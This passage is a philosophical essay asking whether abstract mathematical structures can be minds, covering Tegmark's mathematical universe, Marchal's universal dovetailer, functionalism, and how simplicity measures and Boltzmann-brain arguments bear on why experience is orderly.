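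Tegmark holds that two structures are identical if we can match their items so that all the relations agree. He concludes that if the universe matches a mathematical structure in this way, it is that structure. One objection is that the circuit and the clockwork match each other but are clearly two machines. Tegmark can reply that this match leaves out their surroundings, since one machine might be on a shelf and the other in a drawer. The universe has no surroundings that could distinguish it from its structure.

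A critic can still say that the universe is made of something that has the structure but also has other properties. Tegmark answers that such properties would have no observable effects. The most obvious candidate for such a property is how experiences feel, but many people would say that they observe the hurt of a toothache directly. If the hurt is only a pattern of relations, Tegmark's description includes it, but that assumption is the functionalist premise again, and his argument about baggage can't establish it.

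*Reality and super-reality* (2021) adds that an explanation of space and time can't depend on anything that involves them, and that a purely mathematical structure meets this condition. This is a good reason to state the explanation in mathematical terms, but it doesn't show that the thing explained is mathematical, because an explanation needn't share the properties of what it explains.

Tegmark proposes that all mathematical structures exist physically. Stephen Hawking had asked what "breathes fire into the equations" to make a universe for them to describe, and Tegmark replies that nothing has to. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009), he counts a structure as physically existing if some self-aware part of it perceives itself as living in a physically real world. *String Theory* comments that this reduces the question of physical existence to whether a structure contains self-aware parts.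 We therefore can't use his definition to show that abstract structures contain minds, because we would already have to know that they do to apply it.

### Does arithmetic already run every program?

The logician Bruno Marchal starts from narrower assumptions in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*. He assumes that a doctor could replace all of a person's parts with digital ones, at some level of detail, without changing the person's experience. He also assumes that all universal digital machines can compute the same functions, and that the truth of arithmetical statements doesn't depend on people or the physical universe.

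Marchal then describes the universal dovetailer, a single program that runs every other program by alternating among them. If it had to finish each program before starting the next, it would get stuck on the first one that never halts, and no general method can identify all such programs in advance. In a simplified version without inputs, stage 1 runs the first step of program 1, stage 2 runs the second step of program 1 and the first step of program 2, and each later stage advances every started program by one step and starts a new one. The fifth step of program 3, for example, runs at stage 7, after 23 other steps. If the dovetailer ran forever, it would reach every step of every program, including any program that emulates a brain.

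Marchal argues that a physical dovetailer is unnecessary, although a universe that was large enough and lasted long enough could contain one. He relies on reasoning like Maudlin's about Olympia, which suggests that a computation can require almost no physical activity. Maudlin and Marchal both find a conflict between computational theories of mind and the idea that experience depends on physical activity. Marchal keeps the computational theory and concludes that experience belongs to types of computation, which exist in arithmetic.

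He means that arithmetic contains a true statement for every step the dovetailer would take. Each has the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where P is a property that a machine can check. "Program 3 reaches a fifth step" is such a statement, with n encoding the first five steps. In *Why physical laws*, a mailing-list message, Marchal calls time, space and energy "internal modalities" of arithmetic, which makes time one of the ways arithmetic appears from inside.

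One can escape Marchal's conclusion by rejecting his use of Olympia. Klein's theory of implementation, for example, ties a computation to the activity of its working parts. A separate problem lies in Marchal's stated assumption that arithmetical truth is independent of us, which philosophers call truth-value realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view doesn't imply that numbers exist. Many nominalists agree when they speak as mathematicians that there are primes between 10 and 20, but deny as philosophers that there are any numbers. They can do so consistently by interpreting the mathematicians' sentence differently.

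On one such interpretation, an arithmetical statement describes what would be true if numbers existed. It may then be true that a certain program reaches a state of pain, just as it can be true that a glass would have shattered if dropped, but that truth doesn't make a shattered glass exist. Marchal therefore needs either platonism or an argument that the truth of certain statements is enough for someone to be in pain.

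### Does a structure have a mind, or only describe one?

A common objection is that mathematics could only describe a mind, and a description of heat isn't hot. Tegmark replies that equations describe a structure, while the structure itself isn't a description of anything. This seems right, since the number four isn't a description of four apples. But we can restate the objection without mentioning descriptions. The equation

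∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x²

governs how heat spreads along a metal bar. It also governs how dye spreads along a thin tube of still water, with u standing for concentration instead of temperature. Both processes have this structure, but the water can be cold, so the structure isn't enough for heat.

Functionalists will answer that minds differ from heat because only organization matters for a mind. But there still has to be something that is organized. Any ten outfield players in football can line up as four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards, but this formation is a pure pattern, and a team needs actual players to score a goal.

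The functionalist premise is that whatever has the right structure has a mind, not that the structure itself has one. A platonist can accept this distinction and argue that numbers have the structure. The numbers from 0 to 3 form the counter's loop as exactly as brass wheels do, and a much larger set of numbers could have the structure of a brain. The functionalist must then either accept that those numbers have a mind or explain why they don't.

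But numbers have far too many structures. The same four numbers can form six different loops, and if any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, Newman's objection applies. A platonist can say that each loop is a separate object and that each mind belongs to its own loop. Then it no longer matters that the loop is made of numbers, and the mind again belongs to the pattern alone. *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* takes a similar view, treating experiences as mathematical objects that are also parts of the universes that produce them.

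*Reality and super-reality* tries to answer the objection by claiming that a simple structure can, in principle, demonstrate awareness of itself. Structures can refer to themselves. Marchal explains how a machine can construct an expression that denotes its own description, using only rules for replacing one string of symbols with another. But self-reference is too common to be good evidence of awareness. For example, "This sentence has five words" correctly describes itself, but nobody thinks it is aware.

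### Can something changeless contain a toothache?

Some definitions of "abstract" rule out abstract minds. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) defines an abstract object as one outside space and time, and therefore "entirely non-physical and nonmental". Schneider, in *Idealism, or Something Near Enough*, says that mathematical entities are supposed to be atemporal, immutable, acausal and non-mental, but notes that philosophers dispute whether they are. A definition can't settle whether mathematical minds exist, because a platonist who believed in them could choose another word for them.

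These definitions matter less than the reason behind them, which is that abstract objects such as the number four neither change nor cause anything. A toothache begins, gets worse, makes someone telephone a dentist and stops, so an abstract mind would seem unable to have one.

Tegmark replies by distinguishing two views of a structure. A mathematician looking from outside sees the whole structure at once, and nothing in it changes. An observer inside it perceives one of its dimensions as time. In a simple Newtonian universe, a particle moving at constant velocity is a straight line through four dimensions, and two particles orbiting each other are lines twisted together. An observer is a thick bundle of these lines, woven in a complicated pattern that amounts to storing and processing information. Each position along the bundle has its own perceptions, and Tegmark says that the observer experiences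 the series as passing time.

This shows that a changeless whole can contain change in one sense. Many physicists already think of the actual universe as four-dimensional, with last year's toothache at one place in it and its absence at another. The whole doesn't change, but they don't conclude that the toothache failed to hurt. The mathematics even distinguishes time from space. In relativity, the separation s between two nearby events satisfies

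s² = x² + y² + z² − c²t²,

and time is the dimension with the minus sign.

But the sign alone doesn't make a dimension time, because a mathematician can write the same formula about four lists of numbers that have nothing to do with clocks. Tegmark's rule requires us to discard the word "time" as baggage, so whatever makes the dimension temporal has to come from the pattern. Records might be part of what does. If each state of a system contains traces of the states on one side of it but not the other, an observer in that system would remember only that side and call it the past.

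*Physics from scratch* (2008), a letter about Tegmark's paper, objects that a tenseless mathematical world doesn't explain our experience of the "now" or of things coming into being. It acknowledges that general relativity has the same problem, but adds that most people don't claim relativity is the whole of reality. Records explain why an observer at each moment would call that moment "now". People disagree about whether this fully accounts for the experience of the present, even for physical observers.

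Causation inside a structure needs a similar account. In an exchange with Bruno Marchal (2009), Jesse Mazer suggested defining a system's causal structure by which facts about its history follow from which others, given its laws. For example, when the two-bit counter goes from 01 to 10, "the right-hand bit is 1 at step 1" implies "the right-hand bit is 0 at step 2". Together with "the left-hand bit is 0 at step 1", it also implies "the left-hand bit is 1 at step 2". On this proposal, two systems have the same causal structure if we can pair their facts so that the implications match too.

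Mazer's proposal distinguishes the abstract counter from the printed table. The counter's rule is part of the abstract object, so its states imply one another. The laws that govern ink allow any line to appear below any other, so one line of the table implies nothing about the next. Marchal makes much the same distinction in his reply. He says a description of a computation isn't a computation because it lacks the logical relations between the steps. A platonist can therefore deny that paper thinks while claiming that timeless structures do, which is a more careful position than Moravec's.

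However, these implications don't have the direction of causes, because the counter's rule also lets later bits imply earlier ones, which they don't cause. Records or lost information could supply a direction in richer systems. Even then, "because" would have its logical sense, as in "12 is even because it is twice 6", where 6 doesn't bring anything about. Time and causation inside a structure may be all that a mind in it needs, but only if an experience can consist in such implications. Someone who thinks that experiences must happen will say that it can't.

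### How could anyone know about abstract minds?

In 1973, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a problem about abstract objects that also bears on abstract minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* says that it arises from two plausible constraints on an account of mathematical truth. The first is that mathematical sentences should be true in the same way as other sentences, which favours platonism. The second is that the account should allow us to know mathematical truths, but it's hard to see how we could know about objects that have no effects on us.

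Benacerraf assumed that knowing about something requires a causal connection to it. Many philosophers have since abandoned that assumption, but Hartry Field's later version of the problem doesn't need it. Mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly correct, and a platonist has to explain why without saying that numbers influence mathematicians.

Plenitudinous platonism, the view that every possible mathematical object exists, offers an explanation of how we can know about such objects. If the view is right, any consistent theory is true of some of them, so mathematicians only have to avoid contradictions. We could then know fairly easily that a brain-like structure exists, since we would need only a consistent description of it, but it would be harder to know that it has experiences. We might be able to prove that a part of the structure produces the words "my tooth hurts", but we couldn't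 learn from the proof whether anything in the structure feels pain.

We judge that other people have minds partly because they are similar to us and partly because we can meet them and see how they react. We can't meet someone in a separate mathematical structure. Tegmark defines universes as separate when nothing in one is related to anything in the other, so no signal could pass between them. Simulating such a structure would only show how a physical copy behaves. If someone thinks a structure must be run to have a mind, they would learn nothing about the unrun original from the simulation.

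Tegmark can give a better answer for our own universe. If we are parts of a mathematical structure, we learn about it by interacting with it through our senses and instruments, and these interactions are relations inside the structure. Benacerraf's problem then arises only for other structures. But this answer assumes that we are mathematical, so it can't be evidence for that view.

### Can a functionalist insist on a physical system?

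The simplest way to deny that an abstract mathematical structure could be a mind is to say that a mind requires something physical to carry out its computation. A comment on *Abandoning functionalism* explains that a functionalist can say this by distinguishing two meanings of "function". A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs, as addition pairs 0001 and 0001 with 0010. The functions that matter to a mind are roles with effects on attention, belief and behaviour, such as making an animal avoid something, and numbers don't have such roles.

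Critics may suspect that this puts the causal requirement back under another name. If numbers can have the structure of a brain, requiring that structure doesn't exclude them. The functionalist also has to require something concrete, and philosophers usually define concrete things by their place in space and time or their ability to have effects.

Requiring that a computation actually take place needn't be arbitrary, as chess shows. The rules of chess don't depend on any material, and people can play with wooden pieces, on a screen or by post. In a sense, every legal sequence of moves already exists, including those nobody has played. But nobody has won an unplayed game, because winning requires someone to play. Computational functionalists can likewise distinguish computations that take place from those that don't, while still holding that a mind could run on either neurons or silicon.

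The comparison shows only that this combination is coherent. The word "game" can refer to a sequence of moves or to the event of playing them, and the dispute is about which of these a mind resembles. Remembering, deciding and being in pain all seem more like playing. A platonist can answer that they seem so because we observe them from inside a structure, where things appear to happen. Both sides are then describing the same facts in different terms, and it is hard to think of an observation that would favour either.

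Another complaint is that the requirement makes no difference to the minds it is about. In the mailing-list discussion *Fractal Tardis Brains*, one contributor argues that real things must behave differently from unreal ones. An abstract computation goes through the same steps whether or not anything in our world runs it. The contributor therefore calls the requirement a "zombie theory of reality", comparing it to the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like us but have no experiences.

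Running a computation makes a difference to other things. A physical counter can open a tollbooth gate, while an abstract one can't. The complaint that running a computation makes no difference is more reasonable for a simulation sealed off from the rest of the world. Even there, saying that the people inside wouldn't notice if nobody ran the program assumes that there would be people inside, and if the functionalist is right, an unrun program has nobody in it.

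Resch's question of how we know that we aren't abstract is harder to dismiss. A mathematical duplicate of you would contain your arguments for being physical, word for word. If the duplicate doesn't think, as a functionalist might hold, its arguments give you no reason to doubt that you are physical, because it has no mind to believe them. If it does think, you have no internal evidence that you are the physical one. The functionalist can exclude the duplicate with a general claim about minds, but can't confirm that claim by introspection, because a thinking duplicate would get the same result.

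## If every structure can be a mind, why is experience orderly?

Introspection may not reveal whether you are an abstract structure, but what you experience next could be evidence. If every possible structure exists and the right ones have minds, then many structures share your present memories. In some, the room around you stays as it is for the next second, and in others it dissolves into noise. There seem to be far more ways for a room to dissolve than to stay the same, so anyone who believes all these minds exist should apparently expect noise.

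Egan himself doubts the dust theory, on which a mind's states need no causal links, because our world is so orderly. Its laws are simple and uniform, but he points out that observers could have an enduring sense of their own existence in a much messier world. If the dust contained every arrangement with such observers in it, chaotic surroundings would be billions of times more common than lawful ones. He wrote the ending of *Permutation City*, in which two worlds compete to be the primary reality, to dramatize this dissatisfaction, but says he has never managed to make it precise.

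The two-bit counter shows how large the imbalance is. Its states, written one after another, repeat 00011011. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings that begin with a given long stretch of this run and continue for 100 more bits, and only one of them keeps counting correctly. Allowing up to five wrong bits among the last 100 raises the number of acceptable strings to about 79 million, which is still less than one part in 10²² of the total. A longer orderly past doesn't improve the odds, because in this count the next bit is as likely to be wrong as right, however many earlier bits were right.

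If only people in orderly worlds are around to wonder about order, that could explain why our past looks orderly, but not why order continues. A person whose room will dissolve in a second can still wonder about order now.

A better reply is that calling noise more common assumes a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of histories a share of the total. If the histories go on forever, we can pair each one that counts correctly for the next 100 bits with one that doesn't, just as we can pair every whole number with an even one, so the two groups are equally numerous. The share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ comes from a measure that treats each bit as the toss of a fair coin, and order could be normal under a different measure.

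### Weighting structures by simplicity

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff and others developed a measure that in effect tosses the coins for the program instead of the output. Suppose a universal computer, one that can imitate any other, reads random bits as its program. The chance that it reads a particular program p of length ℓ(p) is 2^(−ℓ(p)). The weight of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

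M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where each program counts only up to the bit that completes x. Short programs dominate the sum, so strings that follow a simple rule get most of the weight.

Suppose a 500-bit program has produced about a billion bits of orderly history and would continue it forever. A program that produces the same history and then prints 100 particular bits of noise needs those 500 bits, about 30 more to specify where the noise starts, and 100 for the noise itself, so its weight is 2⁻⁶³⁰. There are nearly 2¹⁰⁰ different blocks of noise, so together these programs weigh about 2⁻⁵³⁰. The original program weighs 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so order is about a billion times more likely than noise that starts now. If the noise can start at any of the next 100 bits, order is still roughly ten million times more likely.

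This would answer Egan's doubt, but nobody can calculate these weights exactly, because no general method identifies all the programs that produce a given string. In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2017) gives the chance that a string of n 1s is followed by a 0 as roughly 1/n, for most n. So under this measure, unlike the fair-coin measure, a long orderly past is good evidence for an orderly future.

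In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber applies similar weights to whole universes. He assumes that our universe's entire history has a finite description, and shows that histories without short descriptions are improbable. On this view, apparently random events, such as the radioactive decay of an atom, must follow a hidden pattern, because each truly random event would add bits to the history's description. *The New AI* suggests that physicists might find such a pattern by re-examining measurements on entangled particles.

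Schmidhuber also proposes a "speed prior", which favours histories that a computer can produce quickly. Under this rule, all the histories that the fastest general method can't compute within time t have a total probability of 1/t. So the chance of our universe lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ. For example, it has at most one chance in 1,024 of lasting 1,024 times longer. His reason for the rule is that whoever computed our universe has limited resources. Someone who thinks universes exist without anyone computing them can't use that reason. The speed prior also brings back a kind of time, since a mind's weight depends on how many steps it takes to compute its world.

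Marchal's universal dovetailer is a short program that runs every universe, chaotic or orderly, so weighting universes by program length isn't enough to favour the orderly ones. The weight must also include the information needed to find a particular observer in the program's output. Müller (2024) accordingly notes in *Algorithmic idealism* that a person's experience is likely only if both the world and the specification of that person's place in it are simple.

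Tegmark proposed a different repair, in which only structures whose relations a halting program can compute exist physically. This excludes uncountably many structures, but it conflicts with nearly all successful physical theories, which use real numbers with infinitely many digits. It also doesn't remove the noise, since a program can print any block of 100 bits. The remaining structures are countably infinite, so no probability measure can give them all equal weight. Any measure must give most of its weight to finitely many of them, but the restriction doesn't require those to be the orderly ones.

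### Laws without a world

Müller uses algorithmic probability to explain why there seem to be laws at all. In his "bit model", an observer's state is a finite string x that encodes everything in the observer's memory and present observations, conscious or not. The next state is x followed by either 0 or 1, and the chance of the bit b is

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x),

where P is a version of Solomonoff's weight, adjusted so that the chances of the two possible next bits add up to 1. Müller doesn't suppose that any machine runs these programs or that the state is part of a physical world. The formula itself is the law of nature, and it acts directly on the observer's state.

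He then proves that an observer may come to experience something like physics. Let μ be any computable probabilistic law for the sequence of bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for it. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances of the observer's next bits converge to those that μ gives. The observer can then make predictions by imagining a larger process that began in a simple state and evolved under simple laws. Müller identifies this process with the external world. Only the law has to be simple, so unlike Schmidhuber he can allow truly random events.

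The guarantee is weak for any particular law, because 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ is a tiny probability. Müller also doesn't know whether the chances are certain to settle on some computable law. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) points out that the approach doesn't derive the actual laws of motion. In the bit model, nobody ever forgets anything, which Müller treats as a defect of a preliminary version. His theory also implies that an observer's succession of states never ends.

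If Müller is right, what we do to a person in a simulation might not be what that person goes on to experience. Suppose you are watching a simulated woman called Charlie and you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. On your screen, Charlie is astonished. But what she is likely to experience next depends only on her state before the rabbit appeared, and nothing in her memories suggests a rabbit, so she will probably go on living in the old, simpler world. Müller says the astonished figure on the screen is also someone, but not the likely continuation of the Charlie you knew.

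McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate what these chances are chances of. McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external world, argues that a self that jumps from one state to another is like a soul, and leaves the states it doesn't enter empty. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, he argues, something has to connect them, and states outside space and time have no continuity to connect them. For example, one state contains the experience of reading the next sentence, another contains the experience of rereading this one, and both exist. Müller answers that "What will happen to me next?" is a basic question that needs no theory of the self, but agrees that the meaning of the chances needs more work. His theory still keeps an order of states, as the word "next" shows, even though it drops physical time and causation between them.

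### Does the weight depend on the programming language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so simplicity weights do too. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Let s be a string recording a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal computer, the weight of s is about 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A second computer prints s if its program begins with 0, and otherwise ignores the first bit and behaves like the ordinary computer. This second computer is also universal, but it gives s a weight of more than one half.

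The usual reply is that the choice of universal computer matters little in the long run, because any two can imitate each other after reading a fixed translation program. Their weights for any string therefore differ by at most a fixed factor, however long the string is. But that factor can be large enough to matter for the next 100 bits. Suppose we give an ordinary language one extra instruction that means "follow the rest of this program for the first N bits of output, then print whatever comes next in the program". If N is the present length of the history, order and noise are about equally likely to come next. For a history of a billion bits, defining the new instruction in the old language takes only about 30 bits plus a little overhead, so the altered language isn't very complicated.

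Müller responds by choosing one universal computer, keeping it fixed, and counting as predictions only the results that hold for every choice. One such result is that computable regularities that have held for long enough tend to persist. But this theorem also holds for the altered language, because "long enough" is left unspecified. So predicting that your room will still be there in a second requires a preference for ordinary languages. McQueen and Müller compare this to the way physicists assume a quantity is "small" without defining how small. That may be good enough for making predictions, but it doesn't explain why nature should match our preference.

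Müller tried to remove the dependence on language by letting computers imitate one another at random. A computer that is hard to imitate would come up rarely, so the long-run frequencies could serve as weights for the computers. He proved that no stable frequencies exist for the set of all computers. He also argues that any other attempt will leave some ambiguity, because we can always rename the things the strings describe.

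So simplicity weights are at least partly arbitrary. The fair-coin measure is no more neutral, since it treats all outputs alike, while Solomonoff's measure treats all programs alike. Müller defends Solomonoff's measure because it uses only the mathematics of computation and because it agrees with physics where we can test it. The second reason is better, but it means we choose the measure partly because it makes experience orderly.

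### Brains that form by chance

Cosmologists face a similar problem about physical observers. In 1896, Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium, its most disordered state, and that we live in a region that has briefly become orderly by chance. The probability of a chance drop in entropy of ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so small drops are far more common than large ones. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that a universe of this kind should be as disorganized as the existence of its observers allows. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, report that Albrecht and Sorbo took the argument further. In some modern models, Boltzmann brains, which form by chance with false memories, would greatly outnumber ordinary observers.

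Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that Boltzmann brains would form at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that the choice of units makes no difference. If the universe lasts only about as long as it has so far, essentially none will form. If it lasts e^(10¹²²) seconds, there will be about e^(10¹²²) of them, compared with at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers.

In such a universe we would probably be Boltzmann brains, but Carroll thinks we can't rule out that universe just by saying that we aren't. Suppose you test whether you are one by pointing a radio telescope at the sky twice, and you find the same radiation from the Big Bang each time. In a universe that fluctuates for long enough, nearly everyone who remembers getting this result is also a fluctuation, so the result doesn't show that you aren't a Boltzmann brain.

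Carroll himself objects that the theory undermines the evidence for it. We would believe in such a universe because of what we remember about physics, but if it exists, those memories are probably false. He calls theories like this "cognitively unstable", because they can't be both true and justifiably believed, and recommends giving them a prior probability close to zero. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that they are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules them out, as long as we can calculate how probable our observations are under each theory, which also requires a measure.

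The same instability affects the view that every structure is a mind, if we combine it with the fair-coin measure. In most structures with your memories, those memories would be false, including any memory of the arguments for the view. Rereading the arguments wouldn't help, since by the end you would be relying on memories of the beginning. But a believer in abstract minds can keep the structures and change the measure. Carroll considers a similar move in cosmology, assuming that we are ordinary observers however many Boltzmann brains there are. He thinks this is cheating, because it selects observers by whether their memories are accurate, and observers can't check that. Simplicity weights don't refer to accuracy, so they are less open to this objection.

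Müller applies his theory to a universe with 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains in the same state as one ordinary person, Bob. Counting the brains suggests that someone in that state should expect chaos. Müller replies that such a person isn't any one of these brains, just as the number five isn't the fingers of one hand. That person's future depends only on the weights of the possible continuations, and ordinary life on a planet has more weight than chaos. McQueen objects that a state might include unconscious traces of the chaos around a brain, which would make disintegration the natural continuation. Müller answers that this is possible but rare, since nearly all Boltzmann brains form independently of their surroundings.

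### Causes or a measure?

Boltzmann brains show that orderly experience isn't evidence that minds need causation. These brains are made of matter, and for a moment their neurons affect one another as ours do. Even if only physical minds with the right causal structure count, most observers like us could still be about to see chaos. A physical machine that ran the universal dovetailer for long enough would raise the same problem, because it would run every continuation of your present state, each with real causes. Requiring causation excludes the printed table and the dust, but it doesn't make the remaining minds' experiences orderly.

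An orderly future doesn't require causation either, since weighting by simplicity favours order without it. But the objection does show that anyone who believes in a vast range of minds needs a measure over them. This is a problem for the dust theory, which has no obvious measure. If we gave more weight to shorter rules for picking states out of the dust, the shortest rule for the two-bit counter would ignore the dust and simply count.

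Requiring physical causes makes the problem smaller. If only running systems have minds, physics determines how many minds there are and what happens to them, and in a short-lived universe nearly all of them would be ordinary observers. A Platonist has to find a measure without relying on physics. But this advantage comes from believing in fewer minds, and someone who accepted static records as minds but denied that unwritten structures exist would have it too.
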